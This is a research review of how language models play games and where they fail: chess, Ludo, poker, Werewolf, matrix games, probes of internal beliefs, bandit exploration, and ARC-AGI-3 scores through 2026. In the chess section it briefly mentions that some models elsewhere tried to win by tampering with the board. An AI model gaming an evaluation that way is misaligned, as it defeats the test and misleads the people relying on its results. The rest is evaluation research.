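*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none beat the chess engine Maia-1100. A few did worse than a random player, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce a legal move, even though the harness gave most models a list of legal moves. In a separate test, the strongest reasoning models could identify the piece on a given square and list its legal moves almost perfectly, so losing track of the board can't be the main reason they failed to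 beat Maia-1100. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess, it rose from near the bottom of the ranking to first place among models without reasoning.

On Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, models play games against one another. In the chess test, a model gets no list of legal moves. If it makes an illegal move, it learns only that the move was invalid, and it loses after four failed attempts in a row. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro, 1009 for o3 and 236 for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Chessdom, o3 had won the platform's first exhibition tournament against models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

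Stockfish rated the models' positions as roughly equal early in the game, but the differences grew in the middle. Books and websites cover chess openings in great detail, so models may play the first moves from memory. Models in this test can only submit moves, so they can't win by tampering with the board, as some models have tried to do elsewhere.

Elo ratings from different tests are not comparable, because the opponents and scales differ. o3 is rated 758 (at low effort) in *LLM CHESS*, whose ratings approximate those on chess.com; 1009 in Game Arena, which sets its weakest model to zero; and 1334 on ChessBenchLLM, whose ratings approximate those on Lichess.

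Models also play weak moves when they don't have a long game to track. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives a model a single position with one best move. In December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40% of the 100 positions. Five people rated between 1700 and 2400 each tried about 20 of them and solved between 40% and 75%, although their sample was slightly harder than the full set. Several Claude configurations often failed because they used up their token budget without submitting a move. Since October 2026, the harness has prompted the model for an immediate answer when that happens.

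### Dice, hidden cards and secret roles

In Ludo, each player races four pieces around a board and chooses which one to move after rolling a die. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) gave six older models 480 positions and compared their choices with those of a search program. Each model agreed with the program on only 40% to 46% of moves. The rate of illegal moves varied much more between models. It was below 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku but about 40% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

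The two models that followed the rules best played in opposite ways. When DeepSeek-Chat could either capture an opponent's piece or bring one of its own home, it always captured. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually brought its piece home but neglected to bring new ones into play. Jain and Kumar count every move that differs from the program's as a mistake. That seems too strict to me, because the program looks only a short distance ahead and won just 59% of its games against a simple player that takes the best-looking move each turn. In some positions, the model's move may have been as good as the program's or better.

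Poker adds hidden cards, and luck can mask even large differences in skill. Game Arena uses two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em and has each pair of models play 20,000 hands. It deals every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped, so that neither benefits from better cards overall. Each model plays about 180,000 hands, compared with about 3,800 in an earlier online contest, whose results suggested that larger models and those that reason play better. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so Game Arena's results are almost seven times as precise, even before counting the benefit of swapping the cards.

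The harness also shows both players' cards after each hand and keeps the record for 100 hands, so a model has a fair chance to adapt to its opponent. But because the models play only one another, ranking first doesn't show how close a model comes to specialized programs such as Libratus, which already play this kind of poker better than the best humans.

The same limit applies to Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. Werewolves and villagers have different chances of winning, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use about 31,000 games to estimate a model's skill in each role separately. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking in January 2026. Both models could spot contradictions between other players' claims and their votes,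 and use these contradictions to persuade teammates.

A player can also do well in such games because other players break the rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organizers and participants of a competition at the NeurIPS conference, analyzes games between agents from 76 teams. The table shows how many final-stage games contained an error by at least one player.

| Game | Players | What it demands | Games with an error |
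|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 6 | finding or hiding secret roles | 50.3% |
| Codenames | 4 | giving and interpreting one-word clues | 38.6% |
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | dividing troops among battlefields | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | deciding whether to cooperate | 0% |

All the errors in Codenames were illegal clues that gave away a hidden word directly. In Secret Mafia, some players lost track of who was left and tried to protect someone who was already out. The prisoner's dilemma game replaced any invalid action with a default one, so its zero doesn't mean the players made no errors. The percentages count whole games, so a game with six players has more chances to go wrong than one with two.

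These errors distort the rankings. In Secret Mafia especially, an agent could rise in the rankings by avoiding errors while its opponents made them, even if it was poor at deduction. When one team gave its Secret Mafia agent a memory and a step for deducing the other players' roles, its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design won 45% of its games. REAPER helped GPT-5 nano without such training, so whether a memory helps seems to depend on whether the model can use it.

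### Cooperation and coordination

A matrix game is defined entirely by a table of payoffs. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns none. Defecting always earns a player more points in a single round, but two players who defect in every round earn a third of what they would by cooperating.

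Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and other models of its time play matrix games repeatedly, both against one another and against simple fixed strategies. GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, but once the other player had defected a single time, it defected for the rest of the game, even if that player went back to cooperating. Whether this is bad play depends on the opponent. Constant defection earns 5 points per round instead of 3 against a player who always cooperates, but it leaves both players with 1 point per round if the opponent copies GPT-4's previous move.

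Small models can play this game erratically, and letting them talk to each other makes them steadier. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had models with 7 to 9 billion weights play ten rounds against a copy of themselves. In half of the experiment, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before choosing. Lore and Heydari measured how far the average rate of cooperation in each round strayed from a smooth curve. Messages reduced the typical deviation from 0.37 to 0.06 for Qwen 2.5 7B when the game was described neutrally. This measures only consistency, so a pair that defected in every round would also get a perfect score.

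The difficulty in the battle of the sexes is coordination. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2 chooses football | Player 2 chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Over ten rounds, the fair solution is to take turns. Each player then gets 10 points five times and 7 points five times, for a total of 85. If Player 2 alternates but Player 1 always chooses football, they meet in only five rounds, so Player 1 scores 50 and Player 2 scores 35. Player 1 scores 35 points less than by taking turns, having missed 7 points in each of the five rounds when Player 2 chose ballet. Insisting on football helps Player 1 only if Player 2 gives in, in which case Player 1 scores 100.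 If both players insist on their favorite, neither scores anything.

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its preferred option even when the other player alternated between options. GPT-4 could predict the other player's choices when asked, and it coordinated better when the prompt had it make that prediction before choosing.

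## Do models know the better move and fail to make it?

A model can play badly because it misjudges the situation and acts on that misjudgment, or because it has the right information and still chooses a move that doesn't fit. GPT-4 did the latter in the battle of the sexes, where it correctly predicted the other player's choices but chose moves that didn't fit its predictions. Win rates don't distinguish between these two causes. Either could explain why Opus 4.5 walked past a tree in plain view in Pokémon.

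Researchers can test whether a model misjudges a position by comparing its beliefs about the position with the truth. They can ask the model for its beliefs or try to read them from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can test whether the model acts on a belief by working out which move would be best if the belief were true, then checking whether the model makes that move. "Belief" and "knowing" here mean only that the information can be found in the model's answers or activations.

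Van Duijn and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why a model might have the information and not act on it. The model may use what it knows only when the prompt calls for it, or the information may have no connection to its choice of action. GPT-4 improved when it had to predict before acting, which fits the first explanation.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, ran both tests on three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of games in which something important is hidden:

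- In repeated matrix games with two actions, the opponent chooses between the actions with fixed probabilities that the model has to infer from earlier rounds.
- In a simplified poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

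The researchers read the model's beliefs with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a prediction. If h is the list of activations at the last token before the model chooses its move, the probe computes Wh + b, where W and b are numbers fitted to examples with known answers. For the matrix games, they collected 4,000 games, fitted the probe on 65% of them and tested it on games left out of the fitting. They did not change the model's weights. For comparison, they asked the model directly about the hidden information.

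The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

A probe could do the inference itself, using the game history that the activations encode. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the raw history and payoffs. The formula predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, since these are easy to estimate by counting past moves. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. The probe did much better than chance, so the model must have done at least part of that calculation.

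### Where the beliefs break down

The beliefs became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences. In one version, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt gave each type's probabilities. The probes for the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In a third version, the model had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs, and accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance.

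After 15 rounds, the opponent's first and latest moves were also the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. An opponent might exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between, although the researchers did not test this.

The models also reacted less and less to new evidence. Suppose one type plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, seeing A should multiply the odds in favor of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, in round 2 and round 20 alike. Sobotka and colleagues compared the logarithm of this factor with the change in the model's beliefs. In early rounds, Llama's beliefs moved by about the right amount. Later they moved too little, and by round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen below half its initial value. The stated beliefs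 of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which reasoned before answering, also became less responsive to evidence, but more slowly.

### From belief to move

Despite these flaws, the beliefs were good enough for the model to have played much better. Suppose action A scores 2 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while action B always scores 5. If the probe shows that the model believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points on average, which is less than 5, so the model should play B. Sobotka and colleagues made this calculation for 1,000 matrix games. In about 95% of them, the best move according to the decoded belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play.

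The 95% figure includes very small gains. The researchers compared the best move with the model's whole probability distribution, so even a model that gave the worse move a probability of 2% would fall short. They reached the same conclusion when they used only the model's most probable move, but the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.

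The payoffs were random, so in about half of the games one action had a higher payoff whatever the opponent did. In those games the model didn't need a belief about the opponent and only had to compare two pairs of numbers, but it still usually lost some expected payoff. The prompt told it to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't work through the comparison in writing. Much of the measured gap may therefore come from weak arithmetic under these conditions rather than from a failure to act on a belief.

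Llama's preference for the letter A also contributed. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but the probability it gave B when B was better was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

GPT-5.4 mini showed only a small gap between its stated beliefs and its moves in games with two actions, where acting on those beliefs would have improved its expected payoff in 8.5% of games. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%. The researchers did not report this comparison for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, though reasoning mostly removed the letter bias in both.

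### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form that later parts of the model could easily use, but not that they use it. To test whether they do, Sobotka and colleagues changed the activations in the direction the probe had found, for example toward the belief that an opponent held a stronger card. In about 70% of trials in the matrix games, this moved the model's play toward what it would do if the belief were true (chance is 50%). For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was close to chance.

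The effect may be weak because the model is poor at turning an accurate belief into actions, or because its choice depends on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures. A model can also play well without a belief that a probe can find. In a version of the opponent-type experiment that always stated the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the condition where its belief about the type was hardest to decode. It may have chosen directly from the history and the payoffs.

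A simpler environment makes it possible to follow the choice while the model reasons. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid where it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The full map was in every prompt. They defined the gap as

R = max E[v(next state)] − E[v(next state after the chosen action)]

Here v is the value the model seems to place on a state, inferred from its past choices. E averages over the positions that are possible according to a probe, and the maximum is over the four possible moves. R is zero if the model makes the move that looks best given its apparent beliefs and preferences.

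Reasoning reduced R from 0.467 to 0.268 even though the probe located the agent less precisely afterward, so better actions didn't require a more precise decoded belief. But the estimate of v is weak. It predicted 29% of actions correctly before reasoning and 45% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the change in R could therefore reflect errors in the estimated preferences.

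The model's answers about its surroundings are more direct evidence. In three examples, it correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it anyway. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed from a good one to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of its answers about its current state remained correct.

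The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched its preference. It switched every time when the probability of the move it would eventually have made was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. Steering the activations toward a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. So in an agent that reasons in words, a wrong sentence can change the move even when the facts about the position are correct.

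### The arm that nobody tests

In these experiments, the information needed for a good move is already available. Often, though, an agent has to obtain it first, which can mean giving up a reward. The standard model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average.

Suppose the first arm an agent tries pays 0.6 points on average, and another pays 0.8. If the agent stays with the first for 50 pulls, it loses 50 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 10 points in expectation. It never sees a bad result that would reveal the mistake. If it instead pulled each arm ten times and then correctly chose the better one, it would lose only 2 points. *DORA Explorer* (2026) gives the general formula for this loss, called regret:

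R(T) = T × μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)]

T is the number of pulls, μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm chosen at pull t.

A well-known strategy called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives a bonus to arms the agent has rarely pulled. In one simple version, an arm's score is its average reward so far plus √(1/N), where N is the number of times the agent has pulled it. An arm with an average of 0.6 after 25 pulls scores 0.8, while an arm that gave a reward of 0.5 on its only pull scores 1.5, so UCB tries the second arm again. An arm with no pulls has an infinite score, so UCB tries every arm at least once.

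Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on such problems. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the model with 2 billion weights tried 40% of the arms on average. The models with 9 and 27 billion weights both tried 65%, and hardly any new ones after the first ten pulls. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, meaning that the model prefers the best arm it has tried so far. (This is different from greedy decoding.)

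The smallest model also had a frequency bias, which resembles the copying that Gumaan measured after failed commands. When the researchers filled its context with up to 100 repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time, even when the context showed a better one. The largest model chose the repeated action only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy and explored too little.

### Computing the right choice and making another

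To measure the gap between knowing and doing, Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the arm with the highest score, even if the numbers were slightly off. In the detailed results of the version they published in 2026, the reasoning was correct in about 90% of steps, although the text gives the figure as 87%. In those steps, the model chose the arm it had just identified only 24% of the time. In 64% it chose the best arm among those it had already tried, and in the remaining 12% some other arm.

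These figures partly measure greediness again, because a choice counted as greedy only if the best-scoring arm was one the model had never tried. Untried arms have infinite scores, so in those steps the model didn't need the hard part of the calculation. It only had to identify an untried arm and pull it. The model still clearly failed to follow its own calculation, but this doesn't show that it would fail to choose the higher-scoring of two arms it had already tried.

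Smaller models may fail earlier, at the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with three arms, and the model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps. When its reasoning was correct, it acted on it 41.6% of the time. A version trained as an agent for reading scientific papers did so 50.3% of the time.

Schmied and colleagues tried to correct the failures with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an arm, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. After 30,000 updates, the share of arms that the smallest Gemma model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. When its context contained up to ten repetitions of an action, it chose that action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the bias remained strong with many more repetitions. The same method greatly improved the model's tic-tac-toe, as long as the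 prompt listed the legal moves.

The researchers conclude that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But most of their evidence is about exploration and regret in the two smaller models, and the 64% figure comes from the largest model before training, so it is hard to say how much of that particular gap closed.

Two simple changes helped more with exploration. Giving the model a one-point bonus for each new arm during training raised the share of arms it tried from about 50% to 70%. Making the model try every arm once at the start worked best. The largest model then came close to UCB, so it could use the information well once it had it.

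### Exploration in newer models

Several studies found similar behavior in other tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times in a row which of two other agents would do a job. It usually settled on one within a few rounds and often stayed with the worse one to the end. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple scripted strategies beat language models on all its tasks, however many attempts were allowed.

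*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested newer models on simulated laboratory work. The agent has 60 slightly noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 possible protein variants. It can use each measurement to test a new variant or to re-test an old one and check whether a good result was luck. The models ran with little or no reasoning. The table compares them with a simple script that makes small changes to its best variant so far. One landscape is artificial, and the other uses real data for a protein called GB1. The best possible score on both is 8.76.

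| Player | Re-tests, artificial landscape | Final score, artificial | Final score, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

Every model did worse than the script on the artificial landscape, but the differences were small. The differences were much larger on GB1, where GPT-6.1 Sol may have beaten the script. Unlike most of the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro explored enough, but it often chose a winner based on one lucky measurement.

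The three models that re-tested most seemed to have trouble generating new variants. Giving them a summary of their measurements or an explanation of how the landscape worked hardly changed their behavior. A list of untried variants reduced re-testing in all three, and on GB1 it brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 most of the way to the script's score. Giving these models something specific to try would therefore probably help more than telling them to explore more.

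Larger models do better, up to a point. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that models with 8 billion weights explored too little, while Qwen3 performed about as well with 14 billion as with 32 billion. Gemma's results also leveled off between 9 and 27 billion. These comparisons within a family are weak evidence about frontier models, which differ in training as well as size.

The effect of reasoning depends on the task. It helped Gemma try more arms and made gpt-oss more consistent on the grid. But in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts and still explored less than every predictive statistical method in the comparison. Reasoning kept their choices closer to what they had already tried. The paper still concludes that the models act on their stated intentions. Both findings can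 be true if "exploration" in the reasoning texts includes small variations on earlier attempts.

Agents that did open-ended AI research in mid-2026 also settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). After seeing this in trial runs, the researchers required agents to explore for 48 hours before starting a paper. Another agent could waive the rule if it judged that they had explored enough.

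## Can models learn a game they have never seen?

An agent that explores too little does worst in a game whose rules it hasn't been told. Pokémon and chess are poor tests of whether models can learn an unfamiliar game, because models had read guides to both before playing. The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Every leading model scored below 1% at the time. By November, the best score was 79% on the test's standard harness, and the best models scored close to 100% with other harnesses.

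### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the test of the same name, describes 135 handmade games. Each shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest cover only how to reply.

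The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as flowers or keys. A player needs only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

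Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, because the foundation believes models had learned the format of its two earlier tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the right color name for each number in a puzzle, although its prompt did not specify which color each number stood for.

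About ten members of the public tried each game once, with a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes. Each of the 135 games qualified because at least two people finished every level, but most people can't solve all the games. According to the data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 public games, players finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

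### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Time and reasoning don't count. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the level score is

S = (h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken is squared, trying everything leads to a low score. The two best programs in a 2025 preview competition had relied largely on trying everything, and the winner scored 12.58%.

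The human baseline has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original rule, which used the second-best of ten players as the baseline and capped each level's score at 1. In one game, an unlucky early choice could make that baseline impossible to match, so in April the foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap to 1.15. The models' scores barely changed, but later comparisons with "the human baseline" use an easier standard than the one from March. The median also covers only people who completed the level, so it doesn't represent a typical participant.

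ARC Prize weights each level by its number, according to its documentation, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that completes only the first four can't score above 66.7%.

These rules make very low scores hard to interpret. In a game with seven levels, passing the first one at human speed earns 1/28 of the total, or 3.6%. If all games had seven levels, a total of 0.5% could mean that a model passed the first level at human speed in one game out of seven, or that it passed the first level of every game but used 2.7 times as many actions as a person. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so the example of 100 actions against 10 can't occur under this limit.

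### Three ways to misunderstand a game

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the same month, examines how they failed in 160 replays of the public games. Programming agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 doesn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysis of it uses separate runs that prompted it to explain itself. This prompting may have changed how it played.

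In the most common failure, the model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0% on a game that eight of eleven people finished.

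Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about key combinations, was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It scored 0%. Models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. In each case, the model formed a theory of the whole game from a slight resemblance, then used its actions to test that theory. Gemini's search for the tea in Pokémon Blue was a similar mistake.

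The third failure was passing a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Acting on that belief was enough to pass the first level, but the second requires the player to match shapes and push things. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. This kind of error is probably harder to correct than Claude's mistake about its vending machine delivery, because passing the level seemed to confirm it. People got stuck in ka59 too. Of ten players, two passed only the first level and three passed none.

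The two models also failed differently. In the game ar25, two things move as mirror images. Opus 4.7 recognized this by step 4 and passed the first level, but started inventing rules in the second. GPT-5.5 also mentioned the mirror effect, but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on an explanation. Advice to consider more explanations might have helped Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 already had the right one and did not act on it.

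Some of the difficulty seems to come from reading the grids rather than discovering the rules. In a side experiment, *DiG-bench* rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, cleared every level of all five. The text versions don't match the originals exactly, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, and the 0.4% comes from the harder private games. Still, Gemini could evidently work out rules of this kind when it didn't have to make sense of a large grid first.

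### From below 1% to 79%

The table shows how scores rose during 2026 on the standard harness, which gives every model the same instructions and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes.

| Month (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
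| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The two November figures come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

The setup changed somewhat. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new version of the prompt, with an explicit invitation for the model to pass information to its next turn. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% at about the time of this change, so the new wording can't explain much of what followed.

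Many models still score low. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Grok 4.7 at 10% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 3% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 6% in October. Every model scoring above 70% on that list is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Opus 5 was the first model whose play looked clearly different from that of earlier models. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it finished five public games that no model had finished before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that Opus 5 played four of them at or above human level. It also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. Such an equation can replace a lot of trial and error. For example, if a mirror stands at column m, the image of an object at column x is at column 2m − x, so the player can calculate where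 each move will lead.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra developed this into a private shorthand. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to change the lengths of colored mechanisms. One of Astra's notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in the right order, the changes to make to the mechanisms with color numbers 8 and 10. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. The notes therefore contained both what each control did and how to use it to reach the goal, a connection Opus 4.7 missed in cd82. The notes also had to be correct to be useful, and Opus 4.5's notes on the switches in Pokémon's Cinnabar mansion were not.

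Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort, and the foundation does not explain why. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098 for the 55 games, perhaps because the model wasted fewer turns. That is still about $475 per game, whereas the human participants cost about $13 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

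Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did so in a different harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and where it solved nearly everything. This is strong evidence that Astra wasn't winning by trial and error, but weaker evidence that it learns faster than people, because the count leaves out the reasoning between actions. The participants also earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they made, and an extra move often takes a person less effort than working out whether it is necessary.

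When frontier models understand a game, they tend to play it about as efficiently as a person. The points Astra lost on the standard harness were therefore probably mostly on levels it never worked out. Before the launch, the foundation had instead expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

### Does the skill carry over to other puzzles?

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and has not explained the gain. It could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the benchmark's private ones. Guanghan Ning of Fleet AI looked for signs of this with Witness, a set of private puzzles. The Decoder reports that in July, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined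 rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said these results would be consistent with training on data from the same genre.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 in a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by much less.

Fuller results came in September from *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 17 private games with 20 levels each. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When a path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells where this happened. The first five levels introduce the rules, and the later ones mainly test planning with those rules on larger grids. The models received the board as text and could keep a list of hypotheses,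 but they could not run code. A run ended at the first level a model failed to solve within 300 actions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved about five of the 20 levels on average.

Witness uses nearly the same scoring formula as ARC-AGI-3, but its human baseline comes from team members who did not know the rules. The table compares four models on the two tests. Each model played every Witness game five times, for 85 runs per model.

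| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels | Witness games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 | 10 |

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored about 40 times as high as Opus 4.8. On the first five levels of Witness, its score was only a fifth higher. Over all 20 levels, however, it scored six times as high as Opus 4.8, and the four models ranked in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3. The newer models seem to have improved more at planning with rules they have found than at finding those rules.

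Ning and colleagues tested this more directly by telling Opus 5 the rules. They used only the first five levels of eight other games, without extended reasoning. Opus 5 scored 59.9 without help and 63.6 with a text of the same length that explained the controls and gave general advice. With the rules, it scored 97.8 and passed every level in all 40 runs. So on these easy levels, Opus 5 mainly had trouble finding the rules rather than using them. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it could make little use of the rules even when it had them.

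Witness's usual text version of the board also hides part of the difference between models. When the researchers replaced it with a raw grid like the one in ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8's score fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Opus 5's stayed at about 30, almost three times as high. Some of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably came from reading grids better, a skill the text version doesn't require. But the gap is still far smaller than the twentyfold difference on ARC-AGI-3, so Ning's original observation still holds.

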